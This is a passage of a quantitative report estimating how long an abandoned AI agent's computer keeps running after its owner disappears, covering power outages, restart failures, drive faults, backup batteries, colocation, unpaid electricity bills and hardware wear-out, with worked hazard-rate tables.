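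A single year or a national average can also hide rare disasters. Portland General Electric's customers averaged 45.4 hours without power in 2021 and 12.87 in 2024. In January 2026, an arson attack cut off power to tens of thousands of Berlin households for five days, according to Clean Energy Wire. That outage required only one restart from each machine, but it lasted as long as the average German customer's outages would total over almost 700 years at the 2025 rate.

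### From outages to a hazard rate

With f outages a year, the hazard rate from outages is f × p, so the median time to a terminal outage is

ln 2 / (f × p).

At the 2024 US average of 1.5 outages a year, the median run time is about five and a half months if the machine never restarts by itself. It rises to 2.3 years if one restart in five fails, and to nine years if one in twenty does. The next table applies the formula to other places, assuming that their recent outage rates continue and ignoring momentary outages and all other causes of failure.

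| Place | Outages per year | p = 100% | p = 20% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.25 | 2.8 years | 14 years | 55 years |
| United States, average | 1.5 | 5.5 months | 2.3 years | 9.2 years |
| Italy | About 2 | 4 months | 1.7 years | 7 years |
| Hawaii | 4.4 | 8 weeks | 9 months | 3.2 years |
| North Macedonia | About 13 | 19 days | 3 months | 13 months |
| Puerto Rico | About 17 | 15 days | 2.4 months | 10 months |

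A machine in Vienna that can't restart by itself would typically outlast one in North Macedonia that restarts 19 times out of 20. But within any one place, p, the chance that the machine fails to restart after an outage, matters more than almost anything else about the machine. For an agent in the United States with a p of 5 percent, the hazard rate from outages is 7.5 percent a year. The middle estimate for the power supply, motherboard, processor, memory and fans combined is 2 percent a year in their first five years. The two rates would be equal if p were 1.3 percent.

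### What has to happen after the power returns

After a power outage, the agent starts running again only if several steps succeed in order. Each step depends on how somebody set up the machine before the owner disappeared.

After an outage, the firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer, must switch the machine on. Most desktop PCs have a setting that makes them stay off, switch on, or go back to their previous state when power returns. Many come set to stay off. Macs have a similar setting for starting up after a power failure. A Raspberry Pi normally starts whenever it receives power. Most laptops keep running on battery, but if the battery runs out during the outage, many stay off when power returns.

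A PC that switches back on after an outage may still not finish starting. Some PCs stop with a message when they detect no keyboard, a fan that isn't turning or a change in the hardware, and continue only after someone presses a key. For example, a processor fan could fail in March without stopping a lightly loaded agent, which could keep running until a power cut in October. When the power returned, the firmware would detect the failed fan and halt the startup.

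A worn-out clock battery can cause a similar delayed failure. This coin-sized cell on the motherboard keeps the clock running while the machine has no power. A typical cell holds 225 milliamp-hours, so at a draw of 3 microamps it would last about eight and a half years in an unplugged machine. When the machine has mains power, the power supply usually provides most of the clock's power, though the cell still slowly loses charge. A flat cell has no effect until the next power cut, when the clock resets. On some motherboards the firmware settings also reset, which may return the machine to "stay off". A wrong date can also make the computer reject secure connections because their certificates appear expired or not yet valid. Most systems soon correct the date over the internet. Older Raspberry Pis have no clock battery, so they have to correct the date this way after every power cut.

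The computer must next unlock its drive, which many owners encrypt so that a thief can't read the files. A Linux machine with an encrypted system drive usually needs a password to finish starting, unless the owner stored the key in the machine's security chip. Windows PCs commonly use such a chip and start without a password, but a change in firmware settings, which a flat clock battery could cause, can make Windows require a long recovery key. A Mac with FileVault encryption turned on waits for a password after a power cut, so an untended agent on it stops for good at the first outage.

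FileVault could therefore affect many abandoned agents, because Mac minis are popular for running them. An encrypted Mac mini in an average American home would run untended for a median of less than six months, even if its hardware could last 15 years. Nobody seems to have published how many of the Macs that run agents use FileVault.

Once the drive is unlocked, the operating system has to load. It may first repair damage from the sudden stop, which normally takes seconds and needs no help. If the damage is more serious, Windows can stop at a recovery menu and Linux at a prompt for the administrator's password. A power cut during a system update is particularly risky because it may leave some files new and others old.

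The agent program then has to start. A program installed as a system service starts without anyone logging in. One that runs in a user's desktop session starts only after a login, which some owners have made automatic. If the owner started the agent by typing a command in a window, the command doesn't run again after a restart. The machine's fans and lights would be on, but the agent wouldn't be running. Hermes is less exposed to this because a script checks on its services, though that script must also start at boot.

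A power outage also shuts down the router and modem, which often take longer to reconnect than a mini PC takes to boot, so the agent program may start without an internet connection. Most programs try again after a few seconds, but one that tries once and exits stays stopped unless something restarts it. The connection may also come back with a different public IP address. This rarely affects agents like Hermes, which can communicate over Telegram through outgoing connections, but it can cut off an agent that other computers contact at a fixed address.

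If a restart depends on six independent steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time, the machine has a 94 percent chance of restarting, so p, the chance that it fails to restart, is about 6 percent. In practice, many of the steps fail either every time or almost never. Firmware set to "stay off" prevents a restart after every outage, while a correctly installed service starts almost every time.

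### Damage from losing power

Some outages also damage the machine. Lightning that causes a power cut can send a surge into the house through the electrical wiring, and sometimes through a telephone or cable TV line connected to the modem. The voltage may also briefly rise above normal when the utility restores power. A large surge can destroy a power supply and, through it, the motherboard and drive.

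Surge protectors wear out as they absorb excess energy, so an old one may pass on the next surge in full. Some are designed to disconnect their outlets when the protection wears out, which saves the computer but ends the agent's run. There seems to be no public figure for the share of outages that destroy a home computer. Warranty figures for power supplies and motherboards already include some surge damage, so adding a separate rate for surges could count that damage twice.

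A sudden power cut can also damage files. Modern file systems reduce this risk by recording changes in a journal before making them. After a power cut, the system uses the journal to finish or undo interrupted changes. This protects the structure of folders and files, but not necessarily the contents of a file that a program was rewriting. If that file holds the agent's settings and is left incomplete, the agent may fail every time it starts.

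This risk depends on how often the program writes and how long each write leaves the file vulnerable. If an agent rewrites its settings every ten minutes and the file is vulnerable for five seconds each time, about 0.8 percent of power cuts would happen while the file is vulnerable. A program that writes a complete new file before replacing the old one avoids most of this risk. Databases generally keep journals for the same reason.

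A journal works only if the drive saves data in the order the computer requests. In 2013, Zheng, Tucek and colleagues (*Understanding the Robustness of SSDs under Power Fault*) tested whether solid-state drives do so. They cut the power more than 3,000 times in all to 15 drives from five manufacturers while a test program wrote data to them. Thirteen of the drives had faults. The most common fault was that later writes survived while earlier ones disappeared. Some drives had corrupted or half-completed writes, one lost access to about a third of its data, and one stopped working.

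These faults arise partly because an SSD keeps a map of where its data is stored, and holds recent changes to that map in memory that loses its contents without power. Data-center SSDs often have capacitors that supply enough energy to save everything after a power cut, but most consumer drives lack them. The team's extended study in 2016 found faults in 14 of 17 drives.

The results are more worrying for files than for whole drives. One drive died in about 3,000 power cuts. At 1.5 cuts a year, that rate would mean outages destroy roughly one drive in 2,000 each year, far below the estimated 1 to 2 percent of SSDs that fail each year from all causes. But a rate based on one failure is very uncertain. The test program also wrote constantly, while a typical agent's drive is mostly idle. The drives are now more than ten years old, so the results may not hold for current models.

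Hard drives have a different weakness, because their platters must stop and start spinning again. This kind of problem can stay hidden, as it did in a faulty drive model that Backblaze investigated in early 2026. Only some of the drives were affected, and their failure rate was acceptable for a long time before the company noticed that the failures were linked to switching the power off and on. Backblaze hasn't named the model or said what share of restarts ended in failure.

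If a drive fails only when it restarts, its risk of failure depends on how often the power goes out. It could last for decades in Vienna but only a few years in Puerto Rico, so an ordinary annualized failure rate would be a poor guide to its life in a home. Data centers have backup power and rarely restart machines without a reason, so their records include few unplanned restarts.

Power cuts can also come in quick succession. If a fault doesn't clear, a recloser may restore the power several times before leaving it off. A machine that starts automatically can lose power again while still booting and repairing its files. The Oregon index doesn't count blinks immediately before a longer outage, so these sequences appear in the statistics as a single interruption.

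### How well p is known

Nobody appears to have measured p for home computers, including those that run agents. The SSD experiments cover only one part of the machine and Backblaze's case only one model of drive, so the rest is inference from how computers work.

The owner of a particular machine couldn't easily measure p either. If a machine has restarted after every one of n power cuts, the upper end of the usual 95 percent range for p is roughly 3/n. Ten successful restarts are compatible with a p of almost 30 percent. Showing that p is below 5 percent would take about 59 successes in a row, or 39 years at the average US outage rate. An owner could pull the plug 59 times in an afternoon, but that wouldn't test the effects of surges, cold starts after days without power, or aging parts.

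People who run agents around the clock probably have machines that are more likely to restart after an outage than the average PC, because an owner whose agent was stopped by an outage had a reason to fix whatever kept the machine from restarting. At 1.5 outages a year, a machine that has run for two years has a 95 percent chance of having been through at least one. But some owners may have just pressed the power button each time, and agents are so new that many of their machines haven't yet been through an outage.

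The following ranges for p are judgments. The hazard rates and median times assume 1.5 outages a year.

| State of the machine | p | Hazard rate from outages | Median time to a terminal outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step works without help | 1–5% | 1.5–7.5% a year | 9–46 years |
| Restarts usually work, but the setup or hardware is unreliable | 20% | 30% a year | 2.3 years |
| At least one step needs a person | 100% | 150% a year | 5.5 months |

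Using an average p for all abandoned machines would underestimate how many keep running. Suppose 40 percent can't restart without help, and the other 60 percent have a p of 2 percent. The average p is 41 percent, and if every machine had that value, only about 5 percent would survive five years of outages. In the mixed group, nearly all of the first 40 percent would stop, but 86 percent of the others would survive, leaving 52 percent of the total. Outages remove the badly configured machines quickly, so the survivors are mostly ones that restart reliably.

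However, p probably rises as a machine gets older. If a computer runs continuously for a year, faults that would stop it from restarting can accumulate unnoticed in its clock battery, fan sensor or power supply. A long outage in winter may be worse than a brief one, because the machine can cool completely and a worn power supply may not start from cold.

Even a slow rise in p has a large effect. If p stayed at 2 percent, 86 percent of machines would survive five years at the US outage rate, and the median time to a terminal outage would be 23 years. If p started at 2 percent and rose by two percentage points every year, 59 percent would survive five years and the median would fall to about six years. The two-point figure is invented, but p is likely to rise in a machine that nobody repairs.

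### Backup batteries

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) uses a battery to keep a computer running when the mains fails. A small one might contain a 12-volt, 7-amp-hour lead-acid battery, which stores 84 watt-hours. After losses, perhaps 50 watt-hours reach the equipment. That would run a 15-watt mini PC and a 10-watt router for two hours. A desktop drawing 250 watts while it runs a local model would get 12 minutes at best, and usually less, because lead-acid batteries deliver less energy when they discharge quickly.

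Two hours of battery power is enough for every momentary outage and many ordinary ones. Customers of Vienna's grid company went without power for an average of 14.46 minutes in 2025. At one outage every four years, that implies about an hour per outage. But in Michigan in 2022, the average interruption outside major events lasted 2 hours 44 minutes. A small UPS can't cover outages caused by extreme weather, which J.D. Power found lasted an average of 95.2 hours in the US South. Running the mini PC and router for that long would take about 48 of these batteries.

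A UPS reduces the number of outages that reach the machine, but not the chance that the machine stays off after one that does. It may even raise that chance. Many units signal the computer to shut down cleanly when the battery is nearly empty, which protects the files. If mains power then returns before the UPS has switched off its outlets, the computer is off but never lost power at its plug. A firmware setting that responds only to the return of power is therefore not triggered, and the machine stays off. A setting that restores the previous state can fail even when the UPS does cut the power, because the computer was already off.

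The lead-acid battery in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) typically lasts three to five years, and less in a warm room. The UPS beeps when its battery wears out, but if nobody is there to replace the battery, the machine eventually loses its protection from outages.

A worn UPS can also stop a machine when the mains is working. Many units test themselves every few weeks by briefly running the equipment from the battery, and some cut the power if the battery can no longer carry the load. After an outage, some units won't switch on until the battery has recharged, so they stay off if the battery is dead. Others need someone to press a button. The UPS therefore adds another part to the series system, with electronics and capacitors that can also wear out.

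Over ten years, a UPS that nobody maintains could do about as much harm as good. Suppose the mains fails 1.5 times a year and p, the chance that an outage ends the machine's run, is 5 percent. Without a UPS, the hazard rate from outages is then 7.5 percent a year. For its first four years, a UPS covers two-thirds of the outages, which lowers that rate to 2.5 percent, but its own faults add 1 percent a year, for a total of 3.5 percent. After that, the worn battery covers no outages and the unit's own faults add 3 percent a year, for a total of 10.5 percent. At these invented rates, 87 percent of machines with a UPS survive four years, compared with 74 percent of those without one. After ten years, the shares are 46 and 47 percent.

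## Colocated machines, and power cut off for unpaid bills

A colocated machine, which its owner keeps in a rented data-center rack, is much less exposed to outages, heat and dust than one at home, because the data center's operator maintains the building whether or not the owner is alive. The machine's parts still age, and nobody replaces them. The operator may not know what the machine does. According to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), colocation companies rarely record how busy servers are, because they would have to ask their customers for the data.

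Cool, filtered air should keep a colocated machine's failure rates close to those in data-center records, but those records seldom cover old servers. Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centers, found that operators typically replace servers after about 41 months. An abandoned machine stays in its rack as long as somebody pays the fee, which could be longer than that.

### Power failures in data centers

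When the grid fails, a data center's batteries supply power until its generators start and a transfer switch connects them. Most operators also install spare equipment. In the 2026 survey, 44 percent most commonly used two complete sets of power equipment, and another 40 percent had one more unit than they needed. Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026), a colocation company's account of its own industry, covers physical security as well as power redundancy. Locked doors also help keep an abandoned agent running, because a relative can't walk in and unplug it.

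A typical server has two power supplies, which can plug into separate circuits. A Mac mini or mini PC has a single cord, so it stops if its circuit fails, even if the building has spare equipment. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, found that single-corded equipment caused a significantly larger share of power-related outages than in the previous survey. The most common causes of these outages overall were failures of battery systems (named by 39 percent of respondents), transfer switches (34 percent) and generators (28 percent).

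In Uptime Institute's surveys, the share of data center operators reporting an impactful outage in the past three years fell from 74 percent in 2020 to 50 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Among operators with an outage in the 2026 survey, 73 percent rated their worst one as negligible or minimal, and 10 percent as serious or severe. Power was the main cause of 56 percent of the most recent impactful outages, though only 85 operators answered that question. Uptime Institute doesn't count grid failures as a cause, because a data center should be able to run through them.

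These percentages count organizations, which makes them hard to convert into a rate for one machine. An operator with ten buildings has more chances of an outage than an operator with one, and an outage may affect only a few racks. As a rough guide, if outages arrive at a constant rate and 53 percent of operators have none in three years, the rate is

−ln(0.53) / 3 ≈ 0.21 a year.

If 56 percent of those are power failures, each operator has about 0.12 a year, or one every eight years. The average American home has 1.5 a year. The rate for a single rack is probably even lower, although the survey may miss small faults, such as a tripped breaker that shuts off one customer's machine.

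At 0.12 power failures a year, a machine that can't restart by itself, such as a Mac mini with FileVault turned on, would run for a median of nearly six years before an outage stopped it, compared with five and a half months at home. If a machine fails to restart after 5 percent of outages, colocation lowers its hazard rate from outages from 7.5 percent a year at home to about 0.6 percent.

Cooling can also fail. Donnellan and colleagues describe how a maintenance mistake stopped the chillers at a CyrusOne data center in late 2025 and disrupted financial trading for 11 hours. As at home, a computer that shuts down from overheating may stay off after the room cools. Fires are rarer but worse. In 2025, a battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government facility, and the fire permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.

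### Whether hardware lasts longer without people

Among operators who had a significant outage, 92 percent told Uptime Institute that human error played at least a minor part. An untended machine gets no repairs, but it also avoids maintenance mistakes such as knocking a cable loose or installing the wrong part.

Microsoft tested how well servers would run without people by sinking a sealed data center off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Microsoft's *Project Natick* describes a steel vessel 12.2 meters long that held 864 standard servers in 12 racks. The team filled it with dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure, lowered it 117 feet to the seabed in June 2018 and raised it in July 2020. The data center was designed to run for up to five years without maintenance.

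DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives how many servers failed underwater and how many failed in a comparison group on land. The annual rates below assume that both groups ran for the full 25 months and eight days.

| | Under water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 855 | 135 |
| Servers that failed | 6 | 8 |
| Share that failed | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| Failures per 100 server-years | 0.33 | 2.8 |

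The underwater servers therefore failed at about an eighth of the rate on land, the same ratio Microsoft gives. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports a slightly different count of eight failures among 864 underwater servers, possibly through confusion with the eight failures on land. With that count, the land servers would still have failed more than six times as often.

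Chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference this large. If both groups had the same true failure rate, at least eight of the 14 failures would fall among the 135 land servers only about once in 6,000 trials. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because the 95 percent interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 2.6 to 29.

Microsoft suspected two main causes: nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and nobody was there to bump the equipment. DCD reports that Microsoft also credited the steady temperature outside the vessel. Because the trial changed all these conditions at once, the failure counts can't isolate each one's effect.

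A locked, empty house has only one of these advantages, the absence of people. The machine is still exposed to oxygen, humidity, dust and large changes in temperature. A colocation rack has cleaner air and a steadier temperature, but the air still contains oxygen, and technicians work on other customers' machines nearby. Corrosion alone can do serious damage, as it did to the Titan supercomputer, and a sealed vessel of dry nitrogen might have prevented much of that damage.

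Nobody could touch Natick's servers, but the team monitored them from shore for two years and could presumably restart one that hung, which nobody would do for an abandoned agent. Microsoft could also tolerate losing some servers. It planned to take failed ones offline and replace the whole set about every five years, whereas an agent on a single computer has no spare.

The count of failed servers may also leave out many failed drives. The vessel held 27.6 petabytes of disk, or about 32 terabytes per server. Assuming four hard drives per server and Backblaze's 2025 failure rate of 1.36 percent a year, about 99 drives would have failed in 25 months. Only six or eight servers failed. Either the drives lasted far better than Backblaze's, or servers often stayed in service after a drive died, which a home machine with only one drive could not do.

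Natick is good evidence that computers can run for two years without anyone touching them, but it can't show what happens in the seventh or eighth year, when power supplies and fans wear out. Microsoft has ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who runs its cloud operations, told DCD that it had worked but that she was not building data centers under the sea.

### When nobody pays the electricity bill

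An agent hosted at home also needs its electricity bills paid. If the owner lived alone and paid by hand, the first missed bill comes within about a month of their death. Automatic payments continue until the card expires, the account runs out of money, or the bank learns of the death and freezes the account.

The power stays on for a while after a payment fails. In New York, the Home Energy Fair Practices Act requires a utility to wait at least 20 days after a bill's due date before it sends a final notice, and at least 15 more days before it disconnects the home. If an owner dies on March 1 and the payment due on March 20 fails, the utility could send its final notice on April 9 and cut the power on April 24, almost eight weeks after the death. Between November and mid-April, the utility must also try to reach an adult in the home before disconnecting it, which can take longer if nobody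 answers.

Most utilities send many more disconnection notices than they act on. EIA's *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report* (2026) counts 94.9 million final notices to US electricity customers in 2024 and 13.4 million disconnections for non-payment, or about seven notices for each disconnection. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains that most customers who received notices paid in time. A customer who has died won't pay, so the low share of notices that lead to disconnection is weak evidence of how likely an abandoned home is to lose power. The overall rate of 9.4 disconnections per 100 customers is weak evidence for the same reason, and it also counts some customers more than once.

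Utilities reconnected 11.4 million accounts that year, two million fewer than they disconnected. EIA doesn't record how many of the homes that weren't reconnected were empty. A disconnection permanently stops the agent unless a relative pays the arrears, the power returns, and the machine can restart by itself.

Weather rules can add months to the delay. NRECA (2024), the trade association for rural electric cooperatives, reports that 40 states and the District of Columbia restrict disconnections in cold weather, and that 21 states and the District restrict them in hot weather. WTOP's *DC area power providers respond to groundbreaking report on electricity shutoffs* (2026) notes that Maryland and Virginia also ban them in extreme heat and cold. Disconnections peaked at 1.5 million in October 2024, and The Philadelphia Inquirer links that peak to the state bans. An agent whose owner stops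 paying in September might lose power in October or, if the utility doesn't disconnect it before the cold-weather restrictions begin, run until spring. Some protections depend on the customer's income or health, and an owner who has died can't apply for them.

The risk of disconnection also depends on the utility. The Energy and Policy Institute calculated in *New nationwide data reveals utility specific disconnection information* that Public Service Company of Oklahoma made 58 disconnections per 100 customers in 2024, about six times the national rate. The figure counts every disconnection, so some of those customers must have lost power repeatedly. Utilities with smart meters can cut off a home remotely, without sending anyone who might notice that the house is empty.

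### Automatic payments and the owner's estate

An account with a positive balance can keep an agent running long after its owner's death. If no money comes in, the balance divided by the total monthly payments gives the number of months the account will last. A balance of $10,000 would cover a $100 monthly electricity bill for more than eight years, but the same account may also pay the mortgage, insurance and subscriptions. If those payments come to $1,500 a month, the money runs out in under seven months.

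Payment cards usually expire after three to five years, though some companies get the new card's details automatically. Direct payments from a bank account have no expiry date. But American banks must eventually hand an inactive account to the state, commonly after three to five years without contact from the owner, and automatic payments don't always count as contact. Payments may therefore stop before the money runs out.

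Somebody usually notices the death much sooner. The executor, who settles the owner's affairs, tells the bank, cancels cards and closes accounts. The executor may keep the electricity on, because a house is easier to sell with lights and heating. The estate then pays for the power, and the agent keeps running after the owner's own account has closed, until a relative or a clearance company clears the house and unplugs the machine. Whoever ends up with the machine will probably erase its drive. Settling an estate commonly takes from several months to more than a year, but a landlord may clear a rented flat within a few weeks of the last rent payment.

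The power sometimes stays on after an owner disappears. A partner or flatmate who stays in the home normally takes over the bill, and a joint bank account passes to the surviving holder. A mini PC behind a television could then run for years before anyone asks what it is for. An owner who has forgotten about an agent also keeps paying for its electricity, and a mini PC like the one that runs Hermes adds too little to the bill to attract attention.

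### Unpaid fees in colocation

A colocation company learns of a missed payment from its own billing system. Contracts differ, but they commonly let the company suspend service after a written warning, end the contract if the debt remains unpaid, and hold the machine as security. The company can then remove the machine and, after a further period, sell or scrap it. Suspension may begin with the network connection, which makes most agents useless. Cutting the power ends the agent's run as defined here.

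In an invented example, an operator sends a warning ten days after a missed payment, cuts the power after 30 days, ends the contract after 60 and clears the rack after 90. The agent stops on day 30, and the later steps matter only because they make a rescue less likely. If a relative pays on day 40, the machine may start again, but after day 90 it may no longer exist.

A colocation company has a stronger reason than an electricity company to cut off a customer who hasn't paid, because an abandoned machine takes up space that another customer would rent. Laws that protect households from losing heat or light don't cover colocated machines. The company can also switch off a single outlet from a control panel, whereas an electricity company may send several notices before it cuts power to an empty house.

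But a colocated machine can also run longer than one kept at home if the money lasts. At $50 a month (another invented figure), a separate account with $10,000 would cover the fee for almost 17 years, longer than most of the machine's parts are likely to last. A data center isn't cleared out when one customer dies. An executor may not know that the machine exists, and the operator's invoices go to an inbox that nobody reads. If the owner prepaid for several years, no payment can fail during that time.

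### A deadline instead of a failure rate

The following delays run from the owner's disappearance until the machine loses power or someone removes it. They are judgments based on the steps above and leave out hardware failure.

| Situation | Likely delay |
|---|---|
| Owner lived alone in a rented home | 1–6 months |
| Owner lived alone in their own home, and relatives settle the estate | 3–18 months |
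| Owner lived alone, nobody notices, and a funded account pays | 1–5 years |
| Other people stay in the home | No fixed limit |
| Colocation, and the next payment fails | 1–3 months |
| Colocation, paid from a funded account | 1–10 years or more |

A constant hazard rate describes such delays badly. Very few agents lose power in the first weeks, while bills are still paid or the utility is still sending notices, and then nearly all lose it within a limited period. Suppose the deadlines of a group of agents are spread evenly between six and 18 months. A constant hazard rate of 100 percent a year has the same 12-month average but gives very different results.

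| Time since the owner disappeared | Still powered, deadlines at 6–18 months | Still powered, constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 78% |
| 6 months | 100% | 61% |
| 12 months | 50% | 37% |
| 18 months | 0% | 22% |
| 36 months | 0% | 5% |

Assuming a constant hazard rate overstates both how many agents stop early and how many are still running years later. The true hazard rate is zero for six months and then climbs steeply. After 12 months, one in six of the remaining agents loses power during the next month, and after 16 months, half of them do.

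The hazard from unpaid bills therefore can't join the sum of constant hazard rates for drives, power supplies and outages. But the survival probabilities still multiply, as they do for the parts of a machine:

S(t) = M(t) × B(t).

M(t) is the chance that the machine has survived faults and power outages up to time t, and B(t) is the chance that somebody, or some account, is still paying for its power. If M(t) falls by 5 percent a year and the power is cut off after exactly one year, the cutoff stops the 95 percent of machines that are still working. Halving the failure rate would raise that share to about 97.5 percent, but no machine would run longer than a year.

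An average delay is just as misleading when only some agents will have their power cut off. Suppose 70 percent lose power within 18 months and the other 30 percent are in homes where somebody keeps paying the bill. After 18 months, any agent still running is in the second group, and how much longer it runs depends only on its hardware, power outages and the people in the house.

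## How long a whole machine would last

Adding the parts' hazard rates to the hazard from outages gives an estimate for a complete machine. The estimates cover a mini PC at home that uses a remote model, a desktop at home that runs a local model on a graphics card, and a colocated server that uses a remote model. Each machine has one drive and is new when its owner disappears.

### Rates for three machines

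The rates below are for the first five years. Each is the yearly hazard of a fault that stops the agent for good.

| Cause | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, all machines | 1% | 1.5% | 3% | Backblaze's and Google's records; the high rate allows for home conditions |
| Graphics card, desktop only | 1% | 2% | 5% | Puget Systems, Delta and Titan |
| Other parts, at home | 1% | 2% | 5% | Retail and workshop failure records, plus judgment |
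| Other parts, colocated | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% | Assumption: the home range, lowered for cool, filtered air |
| Outages, at home | 1.5% | 7.5% | 30% | EIA's 1.5 outages a year; assumed p of 1, 5 and 20% |
| Outages, colocated | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.12 power failures a year, from Uptime Institute's survey; same p |
| **Total, home mini PC** | 3.5% | 11% | 38% | |
| **Total, home desktop** | 4.5% | 13% | 43% | |
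| **Total, colocated server** | 1.6% | 3.6% | 8.4% | |

The drive rates are meant to suit both SSDs and hard drives. Puget's average failure rate for all the SSDs it has sold is 0.74 percent, but that is a share of drives sold, not a yearly rate. *Disk Failures in the Real World*, a study of drive replacements at large installations, found that yearly replacement rates of 2 to 4 percent were common and that some systems reached 12 percent. Replaced drives have not always failed, so 3 percent is a reasonable high rate for a drive in an untended machine, though a few bad models will exceed it.

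The estimates use higher failure rates for the other parts of home machines than for those of colocated ones. Nightingale and colleagues point out that consumer PCs have cheaper components than servers and face wider temperature swings, more dust, more knocks and more frequent switching on and off. An agent's machine stays on, so it avoids most of the switching, but the other differences remain.

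If these rates never changed, the machines would last as follows.

| Machine and rates | Median life | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini PC, low | 20 years | 97% | 90% | 84% | 70% |
| Mini PC, central | 6.3 years | 90% | 72% | 58% | 33% |
| Mini PC, high | 1.8 years | 68% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| Desktop, low | 15 years | 96% | 87% | 80% | 64% |
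| Desktop, central | 5.3 years | 88% | 68% | 52% | 27% |
| Desktop, high | 1.6 years | 65% | 28% | 12% | 1% |
| Server, low | 43 years | 98% | 95% | 92% | 85% |
| Server, central | 19 years | 96% | 90% | 84% | 70% |
| Server, high | 8.3 years | 92% | 78% | 66% | 43% |

Most real machines would fall between the low and high rows, which assume that every cause is at its best or worst at once. The medians longer than about ten years are far too high because they ignore wear-out.

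### One machine worked through

For the desktop with central rates, the total hazard rate is the sum of the rates for the drive, the graphics card, the other parts and outages:

λ = 0.015 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.075 = 0.13 a year.

The median life is ln 2 / 0.13, or 5.3 years, and the chance of lasting five years is e^(−0.13 × 5) = e^(−0.65), or 52 percent. With constant rates, each cause's share of the failures equals its share of the total rate. Outages therefore stop 58 percent of these machines, the graphics card 15 percent, the other parts together 15 percent, and the drive 12 percent.

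The result hardly depends on the exact rates for the parts. With 1 percent for the drive, 2 percent for the card and 3 percent for everything else, the total would be 13.5 percent, the median 5.1 years and the five-year survival 51 percent. If the agent could switch to the main processor when its card failed, the card's 2 percent would no longer count toward the total, and the desktop would last as long as the mini PC.

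The chance of restarting after an outage makes a much larger difference. Suppose the same desktop has a p of 100 percent, perhaps because its firmware keeps it off after a power cut. Outages then contribute 1.5 a year instead of 0.075, and the total becomes 1.555. The median life falls from 5.3 years to 5.3 months, and only about one such machine in 2,400 would still be running after five years.

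### Adding wear-out

The Weibull distribution, which Min and colleagues fitted to Titan's GPU failures, can also describe the wear-out of a whole machine. According to IEEE's *Weibull distribution*, the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull introduced it in a 1951 paper. Its survival function is

S(t) = e^(−(t/η)^β).

The scale parameter, η, is the characteristic life, the age by which 63 percent of units have failed. The hazard rate rises with age if the shape parameter, β, is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

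NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump with a β of 1.5 and a characteristic life of 8,000 hours. A driver who uses the pump for 800 hours a year reaches 4,000 hours in five years, by which time about 30 percent of such pumps will have failed (1 − e^(−(4,000/8,000)^1.5) ≈ 0.30). A pump that never stopped would reach 4,000 hours in less than six months. For the same reason, an always-on computer can wear out much sooner than an ordinary home PC.

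A single Weibull curve can stand in for the wear-out of all the parts. NIST explains that if a system stops when the first of many similar parts fails, its lifetime tends toward a Weibull distribution as the number of parts grows, whatever distribution the parts follow. A computer has only a few kinds of part that wear out, so this is an approximation. Adding the wear-out to the constant hazard rate gives

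S(t) = e^(−λt − (t/η)^β).

No source gives β for a whole PC. The calculations here use 4, between the 3 assumed earlier for fans and the roughly 5 that Min and colleagues estimated for one kind of GPU failure on Titan. With a β of 4, the wear-out hazard rises with the cube of age, so it is eight times as high at ten years as at five.

The desktop's central characteristic life is 12 years. At that value, wear-out adds 0.45 to the total hazard between the fifth and tenth years, close to the increase of about 0.43 implied by the middle estimates for the drive, the card and the other parts. The mini PC and the server have no graphics card to wear out, so their central value is 14 years. For all three machines, the characteristic life is 17 years with the low rates and 10 with the high ones.

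| Machine and rates | Working after 10 years, constant rates | Working after 10 years, with wear-out | Median, constant rates | Median, with wear-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini PC, low | 70% | 63% | 20 years | 12 years |
| Mini PC, central | 33% | 26% | 6.3 years | 6.0 years |
| Mini PC, high | 2% | 1% | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
| Desktop, low | 64% | 57% | 15 years | 11 years |
| Desktop, central | 27% | 17% | 5.3 years | 5.1 years |
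| Desktop, high | 1% | 0.5% | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Server, low | 85% | 76% | 43 years | 14 years |
| Server, central | 70% | 54% | 19 years | 10.5 years |
| Server, high | 43% | 16% | 8.3 years | 6.3 years |

Wear-out barely changes the central medians for the home machines, because outages stop half of them before their parts grow old. It cuts the server's central median by almost half, and in the low case it cuts the server's median from 43 years to 14.

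For the central desktop, the yearly hazard from wear-out rises from about 2 percent at five years old to 19 percent at ten. By then, wear-out is a bigger threat than outages, assuming the machine still restarts as reliably as it did when new.

Heat makes parts wear out sooner. NIST says that greater stress shortens parts' lives by a constant factor but leaves the shape parameter unchanged. Electrolytic capacitors age about twice as fast when they run 10 °C hotter. If everything that wears out in the desktop followed the same rule, a cupboard that kept it 10 °C hotter would cut its characteristic life from 12 years to 6. Its median life would fall from 5.1 years to 3.9 and its five-year survival from 51 to 32 percent, and almost none of these machines would reach ten years.

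The machine's age when its owner disappears matters for the same reason. A three-year-old desktop lasts a median of 4.3 more years, compared with 5.1 for a new one. A three-year-old server lasts a median of 8.1 more years, compared with 10.5 for a new one.

### Adding the unpaid bill

If the power goes off for good after a fixed time D because of an unpaid bill, the survival function is unchanged until D and zero afterward. The median life is therefore the shorter of D and the median from hardware and outages. The next table gives the share of machines still running when the power goes off, using central rates and wear-out.

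| Time until the power is cut | Mini PC | Desktop | Desktop that never restarts by itself | Colocated server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 97% | 97% | 68% | 99% |
| 1 year | 90% | 88% | 21% | 96% |
| 5 years | 57% | 51% | Under 0.1% | 82% |
| 10 years | 26% | 17% | 0% | 54% |

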